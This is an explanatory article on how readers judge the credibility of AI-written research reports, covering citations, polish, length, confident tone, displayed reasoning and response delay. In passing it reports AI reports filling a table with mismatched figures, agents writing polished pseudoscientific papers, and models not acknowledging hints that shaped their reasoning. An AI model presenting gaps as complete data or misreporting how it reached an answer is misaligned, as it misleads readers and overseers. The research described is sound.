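# Surface credibility cues in AI-generated research reports and how readers misjudge them

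## How people judge credibility online, and what an AI research report is

A deep research system is an AI system that plans searches, reads sources and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI released one in February 2025, and Anthropic described its own that June. The reports have headings, footnotes and exact figures, which readers have long taken as signs of care. These are surface cues, features that a reader can see without checking anything. Researchers had studied how people respond to such cues on web pages for years before these systems appeared, and much of what they learned applies to AI-written reports.

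The example used throughout is an invented report that makes 100 factual claims and cites 40 sources. Eighty of the claims are true and 20 are false, but all of them have the same typeface, tone and style of citation.

OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a full-screen report view with a table of contents, a list of the sources used and a history of the system's activity. The user can download the report as a Word or PDF file and pass it on.

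### How a system makes the report

The user describes the outcome they need, and ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions. Before it starts the research, it proposes a plan that the user can edit. The plan shows what the system set out to cover, so report headings that follow it can suggest a thorough treatment of a topic even when the searches found almost nothing about it.

Then the system searches. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the launch announcement, promised a tool that would draw on hundreds of online sources and take between 5 and 30 minutes. In Anthropic's version, a lead agent works out a strategy and launches several subagents that search in parallel, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* explains. A long wait and a long source list both suggest breadth, but forty listed pages can all repeat one press release.

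Reading is the step that users see least. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Anthropic calls the essence of search "compression" and says that each subagent explores one aspect of the question and condenses what matters most for the lead agent. The lead agent therefore writes at least partly from notes. If a subagent leaves "in one hospital" out of its notes, the lead agent may not be able to tell how narrow the finding was. The user can watch a running log, but the model could write a reassuring entry whether or not it was accurate. One entry in a log that OpenAI published with its launch announcement reads, "This approach feels methodical and precise."

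The next stage is drafting. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, says that a comprehensive report has to combine information from many sources into a structured, logically coherent whole. A language model can produce structure and coherence even where evidence is missing, and OpenAI's launch announcement for deep research contains an example. It compares a deep research report with an ordinary chat model's answer to the same request, which asked for phone statistics and the percentage of people who want to learn another language in twenty countries. The chat answer admitted that specific percentages for language learning were not readily available. The deep research report had a table with the language column filled in for all twenty countries, but not always with the percentage the user asked for. The entries for Germany, France and Italy all use the same European average, the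 86% who say that everyone should speak a foreign language. The American entry gives the share of people who regret losing a language, and the Spanish entry gives the share who learned one at school. The table does mark some of its other figures as estimates, which helps, but a reader who skims it sees a complete column.

Anthropic's research system adds citations after it finishes its research, according to ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*. It hands the findings to a separate citation agent, which goes through the documents and the report to find where citations should go. Most readers would probably take a footnote as a record of where the writer got the claim, but in this design it records where a second agent found a match. The two may well be the same page in most cases, but the footnote looks the same when they aren't.

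OpenAI trained its model on browsing tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The company reports that the model learned to cite specific sentences or passages. It also wrote that the ability to "cite each claim" separates a quick summary from "a well-documented, verified answer". But a citation only makes it possible to verify a claim, and someone still has to check it. OpenAI warned at launch that the system could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately.

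### Credibility and accuracy

Psychologists and communication researchers traditionally define credibility as believability, which rests mostly on how trustworthy and expert a source seems (Metzger and Flanagin, 2015, *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*). Credibility is the reader's perception, not a property of the page, so two people can judge the same page differently without either having misread it.

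Unlike credibility, accuracy doesn't depend on the reader. Suppose one person believes every claim in the invented report and another believes half of them. The report is more credible to the first reader, but 80 of its 100 claims are true in both cases. The first reader has accepted 20 false claims, and the second may have rejected dozens of true ones. Making the report more credible would therefore help the second reader only if the additional claims they came to believe were the right ones, and it can't help the first reader, who already believes them all.

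B.J. Fogg, the experimental psychologist who directed Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab, and the researcher Shawn Tseng distinguished four kinds of credibility. Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology* applies them to the web:

- Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions, as when someone trusts a site because its address ends in ".org".
- Reputed credibility comes from third parties. The book's example is a site that won an award from *PC Magazine*.
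- Surface credibility comes from simple inspection and first impressions. A site looks professional, so people believe it.
- Earned credibility comes from experience over time, such as years of orders from an online bookshop that arrived as promised.

### The Stanford studies

Fogg's lab studied web credibility for four years, with more than 6,500 participants across its studies. In questionnaires the lab ran in 1999 (published in 2001) and 2002, people rated how more than 50 features of a website would affect its credibility. They said they would find a site more credible if it looked professionally designed.

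In the best-known study, *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (2002), Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues asked people to compare live websites. They chose 100 sites in ten categories, such as health, finance and news, and recruited 2,684 people through charities, offering a $5 donation for each participant. Software assigned each participant a category at random and picked two sites from it. The participant visited both, ranked one as more credible and could leave comments explaining why. Two coders sorted the 2,440 comments by topic, a third settled disagreements, and one comment could count under several topics. In 2003, their lab published a conference paper on how users evaluate credibility.

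| Topic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Design look (layout, typography, colours, images) | 46.1% |
| Information design or structure | 28.5% |
| Information focus | 25.1% |
| Information accuracy | 14.3% |
| Information bias | 11.6% |
| Identity of the site's operator | 8.8% |
| Privacy policy | under 1% |

"Just looks more credible," wrote one participant from New Jersey. Participants commented on design somewhat less often for health sites (41.8%) than for finance sites (54.6%), but such comments were common for all types of sites. In a parallel study, 15 health and finance experts looked at the same sites in their fields. They cared much less about appearance and far more about where the information came from.

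The 46.1% is a share of comments, although the executive summary describes it as "nearly half of all consumers". Design look was also perhaps the broadest coding category, which inflates its share. The participants were doing a favour for a charity, and Fogg and colleagues expected that someone looking up a relative's illness would rely less on appearance, though it would still matter.

A more basic problem is that a comment records what a person could put into words afterwards, which may not be what influenced them. Fogg and colleagues concede that noticing and commenting "are not exactly the same things", but argue that the comments reflect what people noticed to a substantial degree. They also suspect that people kept quiet about confusing text because they didn't like to admit they hadn't understood it. The study is therefore good evidence that people think of design when they explain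 their judgments, but much weaker evidence of how much design changed those judgments. Measuring that takes an experiment that varies the design and keeps the content the same.

### Noticing a cue, then interpreting it

Privacy policies gave Fogg's group a puzzle. In a telephone poll of 1,500 American internet users in 2002, people called features such as a privacy policy vital to a site's credibility. A few months later, participants looking at real sites hardly ever mentioned one. Fogg, in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, reconciled the two results by splitting a credibility judgment into two stages. First a person notices an element of the page (prominence), and then they judge it as good or bad (interpretation). Fogg writes the relation as a product:

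prominence × interpretation = credibility impact

The poll measured only how people interpret a cue, because the interviewer's question had already drawn their attention to it. This matters because a cue's average effect also depends on how many people notice it. Suppose that a privacy policy adds 10 points of trust for anyone who reads it, but only one visitor in a hundred does. Its average effect across all visitors is a tenth of a point. An attractive layout that adds only 3 points, but that 90 visitors in a hundred notice, has an average effect of 2.7 points.

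Prominence depends on the person's motivation and ability, the topic, the task, their experience and individual differences. Interpretation depends on their assumptions, their knowledge and the context. Fogg uses this to explain why typing errors in an earlier experiment damaged credibility more when people badly needed the information: they were looking harder, so they saw more of the errors. Fogg calls the theory preliminary and admits that it may look like organized common sense. It has no units for either factor, and so far it has succeeded only in explaining results that were already known. It is still useful for thinking about a report's footnotes. A citation that doesn't support its sentence would reduce the trust of anyone who noticed, but noticing takes a click and some reading, while everybody can see the footnote number.

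In *The MAIN Model* (2008), S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, examines the second stage in more detail. He starts from four capabilities of digital media: modality, agency, interactivity and navigability. Each capability provides cues. A cue triggers a heuristic (a rule of thumb already in the person's memory), and the person uses it to judge quality and then credibility. Someone who sees a long message may apply the rule "length implies strength" before reading it. They often don't know they have applied a rule and can only report that the message feels credible, which is one more reason to be careful with the Stanford comments.

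The rule that most obviously applies to AI is Sundar's machine heuristic: if a machine chose something, the choice must be objective and free of ideological bias. It comes from an experiment Sundar ran with Clifford Nass, in which participants read identical online news stories attributed to news editors, other users, the participants themselves or the computer. Participants rated the stories as higher in quality when they thought the computer had picked them than when they thought editors had, though other users were the most popular source. Sundar says the machine heuristic probably explains the computer's advantage over editors, but the computer was only said to have selected the stories, not written them. Sundar also expects a human-like interface to weaken the effect, so a chatty assistant may benefit less than a plain results page.

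The MAIN model's weakness is that it can fit almost any outcome. A flashy new feature may trigger a "coolness" heuristic that raises credibility or a "bells-and-whistles" heuristic that lowers it, and the model doesn't specify in advance which effect will be stronger. This makes it more useful as a list of things to test than as a source of predictions.

### How much people check

All this matters more because people seldom check what they read online. In the research that Metzger and Flanagin review, internet users say that they verify online information only "rarely" to "occasionally", and they favour the quickest and easiest methods. They may check even less than they say. In a study with 574 participants, Metzger and Flanagin observed people's behaviour as well as asking about it, and those who reported more checking tended to do less of it. A survey in which users of a deep research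 tool say that they check the sources is therefore weak evidence that they do. A record of which links they opened would be better evidence, though opening a link doesn't prove that anyone read the page.

Metzger and Flanagin don't regard shortcuts as foolish, because people have limited time and there is growing evidence that simple rules can work as well as more laborious methods. They also find that people look more carefully when the stakes are high and when they know the subject. A shortcut works well as long as the cue tends to accompany good information, and AI reports may have weakened that connection.

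### What carries over to an AI report

People reading AI reports have the same limited time as other online readers, so the findings about what readers notice and how little effort they make should carry over fairly well. The sources of credibility have changed more. An AI report often has no named author and no publisher who stands behind its contents, so readers have little basis for reputed credibility. Presumed credibility comes from their assumptions about the tool, or about computers in general. Earned credibility can grow as someone uses a system for months and finds it helpful, but a false figure that nobody checked does nothing to reduce it.

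The reputation of a report's sources can still affect how much readers trust the report. Metzger and Flanagin observe that when an aggregator gathers information from many places, people may take the aggregator itself to be the source. Readers may also trust a sentence because its footnote cites Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, even though Eurobarometer's staff never saw the sentence. A later section covers experiments that measure how much trust AI citations add. Users can also tell OpenAI's system to search only sites they already trust, which improves the pool of sources but doesn't guarantee that the report represents them correctly. Readers who practice lateral reading, the habit of leaving a page to see what others say about it, have to look up something else when the page has no owner.

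With so little else to go on, readers probably rely on surface cues more than they did on the web in 2002. This is an inference from the older studies, none of which tested AI reports. The cues also take less effort to produce now. Fogg and colleagues remarked that good visual design and a good information structure "require talent and hard work", so visitors could at least infer from a polished site that somebody had made an effort. Fogg (2002), in *Stanford Guidelines for Web Credibility*, warned designers that even small typing errors hurt a site's credibility more than most people imagine. A language model seldom makes typing errors, and it can format an inaccurate report as neatly as an accurate one.

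## How to tell whether a credibility cue is misleading

A footnote or a neat layout misleads readers when they rely on it more than its connection with accuracy justifies. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model distinguishes a cue's validity from its use. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, illustrate the model with someone guessing a stranger's age from cues such as hair colour, skin and posture. A cue's validity is its correlation with the person's real age, cue use is its correlation with the guesses, and "achievement" is the match between guesses and real ages. In a report, whether a claim is true corresponds to the real age, and how far the reader trusts the claim corresponds to the guess.

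Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, thought that a well-adjusted perceiver would rely most on the most valid cues. But people can rely on a cue less or more than its validity warrants, and he suspected that many social stereotypes involve relying on it too much. Height, for example, correlated with IQ at only about 0.10 or 0.15, so anyone who takes tall people to be much cleverer is relying on height far more than its validity warrants.

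Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, explain an equation that links these parts. Without a small term for non-linear knowledge, it is:

achievement = knowledge × predictability × consistency

Knowledge is how closely the judge's weighting of the cues matches the best possible weighting. Predictability is how well all the cues together predict the truth, and consistency is how steadily the judge applies their own weighting. None of the three can exceed 1, so the judge's accuracy can't exceed the predictability of the cues. If all the surface cues in a report together correlate at 0.2 with accuracy, even someone who weighs them perfectly can't do better than 0.2. Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In one study in the meta-analysis, three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease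 from 193 biopsy slides, and their judgements correlated at −0.001 with how long the patients lived.

People can learn how far to trust a source, but they seem to need feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. A report can't answer objections as these assistants did, so the percentages may not apply to reports. But people reading about an unfamiliar subject rarely get feedback either.

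### The likelihood ratio

For a cue that is either present or absent, a convenient measure of validity is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(cue | true) / P(cue | false)

This is the share of true claims that have the cue, divided by the share of false claims that have it. A ratio above 1 makes the cue evidence for a claim, a ratio below 1 makes it evidence against, and a ratio of exactly 1 makes it worthless. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

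odds of truth after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a report has 80 true claims and 20 false ones, so any given claim is 80% likely to be true. If 90% of the claims in each group have citations, then 72 true claims and 18 false ones are cited. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a cited claim is still 80% likely to be true. A reader who believes cited claims with 95% confidence overtrusts them by 15 percentage points.

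Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so this reader is treating the footnote as a cue with a ratio of 4.75. A support check, which means opening the source to see whether it supports the sentence, could have that ratio. Suppose 95% of the true cited claims pass the check and 20% of the false ones do, perhaps because the source itself is wrong. About 68 true claims and 4 false ones pass, so a claim that passes is 95% likely to be true, which is how confident the reader was after seeing only the footnote. Only one in five of the claims that fail is true.

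Looking only at true claims is an easy mistake. Even if 90% of the accurate claims had citations, citations are not evidence of accuracy if the inaccurate claims had them just as often. Estimating the ratio for a real system requires checking a sample of claims first, then counting the cue separately in the true and false groups. The false group is usually small, so the estimate is rough.

Readers sometimes rely on cues that are about equally common in the kinds of text they are trying to tell apart. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) reports that people took first-person pronouns and family words as signs of a human author, although these were as common in AI-written self-descriptions as in human-written ones.

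*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that a claim's accuracy depends more on whether a source supports it than on whether the answer cites that source. Claims in ChatGPT's answers that were supported by their own citations had an average factuality score of 3.47. Claims supported only by search results that ChatGPT hadn't cited scored nearly as high, at 3.33, and claims supported by neither scored lower. Reports with more citations aren't necessarily more accurate. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a test of deep research agents, OpenAI's models produced the most citations but scored 39–59% on factual accuracy, against 77% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That comparison covers only a few models, all since superseded, and doesn't show how strongly a citation indicates accuracy within any one report.

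### Why cheap cues lose their validity

A cue is valid only in a particular setting. Signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973, explains why a footnote used to be good evidence that the writer had read the source, and why that can change. A signal is informative when it is easier to produce for people who have the quality it indicates than for people who don't. Someone who has read a study can cite it in a minute, while someone who hasn't may need an hour to find one that fits. If neither writer will spend more than ten minutes on a footnote, only the first will add it, so readers can infer that the writer did the reading. A language model can add one in seconds whether or not the source supports the sentence, so readers can no longer make that inference.

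Exact figures were a slightly different case because inventing "37.4%" was always easy. But a writer who had measured something already had the figure, and anyone who invented one risked being caught. Training on human preferences may also have encouraged models to add such details, as discussed in a later section.

Job applications provide some of the clearest measurements of a signal becoming less informative. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal with their price. Before language models were widely used, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to prefer tailored proposals because tailoring predicted effort, and effort predicted whether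 the worker would complete the job. After language models became widely used, tailoring no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined how employers on the same platform responded when that tool arrived in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters had used it. As tailoring became a less valid cue, employers relied on it less. The drop was larger among employers who had hired recently and had seen how earlier hires turned out. Readers of a report seldom get that kind of feedback.

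Employers then gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake. But a cue that is hard to fake can still be uninformative. Galdin and Silbert estimated that workers' observable characteristics, including reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

The relationship between a credibility cue and quality can even reverse. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern. The study can't establish cause, its method for detecting AI use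 is imperfect, and its data end in June 2024, before deep research systems arrived. Publication is also only a rough proxy for quality.

Outside a marketplace, people may be slower to adjust. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the wide use of generative AI. It names three qualities that make a signal seem costly: being hard to fake, verifiable and self-sacrificing. Footnotes are much easier to fake than they were, but readers can still verify them by opening the source.

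### Discernment and general trust

If a reader starts to believe fewer false claims, they may have become better at telling true from false, or they may just believe less of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. A true claim that the reader believes is a hit, and a false claim that the reader believes is a false alarm. Two numbers then describe the reader:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

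threshold: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A higher d′ means better discernment, and zero means none. A reader with a negative c tends to accept claims, and one with a positive c tends to reject them.

Suppose that a reader of the invented report sees a warning that AI makes mistakes, or learns to check sources instead. The results might be:

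| Reader | True claims believed (of 80) | False claims believed (of 20) | Correct judgements (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 76 | 16 | 80 | 0.80 | −1.24 |
| After a warning | 60 | 9 | 71 | 0.80 | −0.27 |
| After learning to check | 76 | 9 | 87 | 1.77 | −0.76 |

With the warning, the reader rejects 20 true claims instead of 4, makes more mistakes overall and is no better at telling true claims from false ones. A study that counted only false claims would miss this and report that the warning cut overreliance by 44%.

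The proportion of false claims in an experiment can hide the problem. If half the claims were false, the same shift in threshold would raise correct judgements from 57.5% to 65%. A warning could therefore improve readers' judgements in the laboratory but worsen them when people read a mostly accurate report.

The choice of formula also affects the result. Some researchers measure discernment by subtracting belief in false claims from belief in true ones. In the example, that difference doubles after the warning, from 15 to 30 points, although d′ stays the same. But d′ assumes that the reader's impressions of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width. Researchers can rely less on this assumption by collecting graded ratings and calculating the area under the curve (AUC), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. The difference score and AUC can also give different results.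 *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) found that a full briefing on misinformation strategies didn't significantly widen the gap between ratings of true and false claims, but a secondary AUC measure improved slightly (p = .047).

Researchers have mistaken general distrust for progress. Earlier evaluations of *Bad News*, a game that teaches people to spot misinformation, focused on how players rated fake news. When *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* measured responses to both real and fake news, players had become better at detecting fake news and more distrustful by about the same amount, with no significant gain in discernment. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, raised the same concern after experiments with 6,127 people in the United States,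 Poland and Hong Kong. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, this side effect may be partly an artefact of study design.

### What studies measure

Studies of AI advice often report a single outcome and call it trust or reliance. The common outcomes answer different questions:

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
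|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Whether a cue makes an answer more credible | Whether people act on it, and whether they trust the right claims |
| Agreement with the AI | How often people end up with its answer | Whether they would have given that answer anyway |
| Clicks on sources | Whether people try to check | Whether they read the page and notice a mismatch |
| Accuracy of the final answer | Whether people end up right | Whether the reader or the system deserves the credit |

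Researchers can improve on measuring plain agreement by asking people for an answer before and after they see the AI's advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that do this, switch fraction and weight of advice. Switch fraction is how often people change their answer to the AI's. Weight of advice is what fraction of the way they move towards the AI's answer, so someone who first guesses 40, sees the AI answer 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of 0.75. To use either measure to test whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers must analyse the two kinds of advice separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition that requires this separation, because it defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

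A better AI system can raise final accuracy, which seems the most practical measure, without any change in the reader. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for final accuracy that adds the probabilities of three cases: the person and the AI are both right, the person is right and rejects wrong advice, or the person is wrong and accepts right advice. For example, a person might be right 60% of the time alone and accept 95% of the correct advice that contradicts them and 80% of the incorrect advice. If their errors are independent of the AI's, their final accuracy is 81% with an AI that is right 80% of the time and 94% with one that is right 95% of the time, although they are no better at spotting the AI's errors.

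### Cheaper checks and added authority

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies in June 2026 to find out what makes people notice AI errors. It focuses on systems that organizations offer to provide information on their behalf, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's assistant. The review separates scepticism (realizing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Someone can doubt an answer and still follow it, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Only one study lists signal-detection sensitivity and bias as its outcome.

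The review's most useful distinction for report design is between cues that make an answer easier to check, as source links can, and cues that only make it seem more authoritative or complete, as explanations often do. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues that the review highlights, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the cues reviewed.

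A footnote makes a claim easier to check if the reader opens the source, but otherwise only makes the claim look more authoritative. Designers therefore can't classify a cue by its appearance and need to know how readers use it. The review by Blanchard and colleagues doesn't establish this, because few of its studies observed checking directly and most involved related tasks such as quizzes and product searches. The reviewers note that the evidence suggests some cues encourage people to attempt a check while others help the check succeed, but that the studies didn't test this.

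## Layout, length, tone and visible reasoning

A reader of the invented report notices its layout, length and tone before weighing any of its claims. All 100 claims share these features, so these features can't help the reader pick out the 20 false ones. They could help a reader choose between reports, but only if the better-looking reports were also more accurate.

### Layout and polish

A tidy structure makes the writer seem careful. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites earlier research in which people trusted AI output more when it was well structured and fluent, whether or not it was factually correct.

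*PseudoBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that carry out a research project and write it up as a paper, gives an idea of how far polish and truth can separate. The researchers collected 200 pseudoscientific claims, each with some supposed evidence, and had seven agents write a paper in support of each claim. An AI judge gave every paper three scores from 0 to 100:

- Quality is how much the paper resembles a formal research paper, including its structure, method section, figures and formatting. The judge's instructions were to ignore whether the content was true.
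- Alignment is how faithfully the paper sticks to the pseudoscientific claim, without correcting or weakening it.
- Persuasiveness is how well the paper makes the claim look scientific, for example with misused terminology or pseudo-data.

A high score is therefore bad news on alignment and persuasiveness. In the original prompt, the researchers told the agents to argue for the claim and not to turn the task into a truth check. They then gave one agent, OpenAI's Codex, a neutral prompt without those instructions:

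| Prompt | Quality | Alignment | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0 | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| Neutral | 89.1 | 42.5 | 19.7 |

With the neutral prompt, 48.5% of the papers rejected the claim or substantially weakened it, up from 7%. The papers were much less misleading, but their average polish had hardly changed, so a reader who judged them by polish would have had almost no way to tell the two sets apart.

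A human annotator who scored 100 of Codex's papers agreed closely with the judge. But no ordinary readers took part, so "persuasiveness" is a checklist rating, not a measured change in beliefs. The researchers also picked the most absurd claims they could find, which many readers would reject regardless of formatting. Errors in an ordinary report are harder to spot, and good formatting is almost no evidence that a report is free of them.

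### Fluent prose

Many readers treat style as a clue to whether a person or a model wrote something. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 69 people with a background in machine learning. Each research paper in the study had three abstracts: the original, one that a small language model wrote from the full text, and a version of the original that the model had edited.

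About half the participants had to guess which kind of abstract they were reading. They were right in 35 of 98 cases, close to the rate expected by chance. Of the 33 abstracts the model had written from scratch, they recognized three and attributed 20 to a human working alone.

Participants favourably rated the clarity and conciseness of abstracts they believed a human had written. Trust didn't vary significantly with believed authorship, but participants took only ten abstracts to be entirely the model's work, so the study could easily have missed a difference. It's also unclear whether believing a human wrote an abstract led to the favourable ratings or the reverse, because someone who finds an abstract clear may conclude that a person wrote it.

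When participants could compare all three versions of an abstract, they chose the one written by a person and edited by a model 45% of the time. This preference came mainly from participants who knew which version was which. Among the others, no version was significantly more popular, so the edited version's appeal may have come partly from knowing how it was produced. The study measured impressions and didn't test whether the preferred abstracts were more faithful to the papers.

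### Length and confident wording

A long explanation can make the writer seem to know the subject. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that impression is justified. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. For 179 of the 301 participants, the explanations varied in length and in how sure they sounded. In one version of the experiment, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest responses had about nine words, with only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

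People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But the explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

A longer report can be more likely to contain errors. If 80% of claims are true and the errors fall at random, a passage with two claims has a 64% chance of being free of errors, while one with ten claims has about an 11% chance. A longer report may well be more useful, but its reader has more errors to find.

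Confident wording also had a strong effect. People were most confident in answers worded with "I am sure", less confident with "I am somewhat sure", and least confident with "I am not sure". Unlike length, this cue could be a good one, because the probabilities the models assigned to their answers separated right from wrong with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' default explanations managed only about 0.6. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although their own answers to the questions didn't improve.

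A confident sentence therefore deserves weight only if the system sounds less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, and readers seldom know whether it does. The experiment used short answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all since superseded, so newer systems may express confidence that better matches their accuracy.

Confidence can also put people off. *How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025) describes a master's thesis at Aalborg University in which 24 people worked through 20 yes/no questions with a chatbot. The chatbot answered confidently or hesitantly, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Participants found the confident answers more credible and, after reading them, more often chose the chatbot as their main source. But some became suspicious, especially when the chatbot couldn't back up its claims. "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately," one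 said. The sample is too small to show how common this reaction is.

### Displayed reasoning

Many systems show reasoning steps alongside an answer. Readers may take these steps as a record of how the model reached the answer, and may trust the answer more if the steps look sensible. Explanations can sway people even when they have relevant knowledge of their own. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that model-written arguments for or against answers to common-sense questions changed how plausible people found those answers.

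Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, varied the content of the reasoning, how certain it sounded and how it appeared on the screen. The 68 participants each saw answers to six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The reasoning either was sound or contained a planted error. In the flawed Miami version, the first step puts the city in California, but the reasoning still reaches the correct conclusion that it isn't on the West Coast. Some versions ended with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt about the reasoning.

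Participants accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with a planted error in the reasoning, so many of them either missed the error or didn't think it mattered. They accepted 96% of answers that ended with a confident sentence, 91% of those with no such sentence and 84% of those that ended with a doubtful one. The gap between confident and doubtful endings was 12 points, compared with 8 for the planted error, even though the closing sentences contained no evidence. Showing the reasoning at once, after a short delay or only when the participant clicked a button made no significant difference, but each of those groups had only 22 or 23 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

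In the Miami example, the answer is right even when the reasoning is wrong. If the other answers were right too, anyone who rejected one was wrong, and the study can't show whether displayed reasoning leads people to accept false answers.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, included wrong answers. Participants judged a model's answers to eight difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, four answered correctly and four incorrectly. There were 25 people in each group. The last column below applies the formula for d′, the measure of discernment from the previous section, to the published percentages:

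| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept more answers, whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments on both sides improve discernment. The effect looks milder in their figures, where people who saw a full trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. Their d′, a measure of discernment, was as high as that of people who saw both sides. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 percentage points. Each percentage is based on roughly 100 judgements, so differences this small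 could be due to chance.

In a larger study, *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved ten logic problems with an AI's help. Summaries of the AI's reasoning increased trust but not performance, and full traces made performance worse. Participants in every group substantially overestimated how well they had done. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of the smaller study, which asked people to judge an AI's answers rather than solve problems.

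*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning traces of three models. The hints reliably changed the answers, so traces do affect what a model concludes. But when asked, the models didn't acknowledge the influence, so a model's own account of how it reached an answer can leave out something decisive. Displayed steps add little support to an answer until someone checks them. They are most useful for finding specific claims to check, such as the claim that Miami is in California.

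### Waiting for the answer

People sometimes read a delay as a sign of thought. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of chatbots that display their thinking, participants commonly took thinking time as a sign of effort. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each answer to begin. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with about 6.1 in the other two groups. They also rated the answers slightly less useful than the 9-second group did. Ratings of trustworthiness didn't differ significantly. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% described it as the AI thinking or processing.

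Slow responses don't always help. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people talked with virtual characters, and most rejected the slowest system.

On compar:IA, a French government website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes reused a stored answer, which typically filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds. A fresh answer appeared gradually, over a median of 4.3 seconds. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. Leaving out ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also 7 percentage points more likely to call it incorrect when it appeared at once.

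Watching the text unfold seems to have mattered more than the length of the wait. Chen and colleagues found that answers delayed by busy servers did no better in the votes. Since a delay may reflect server traffic rather than thought, there is good reason to give it no weight.

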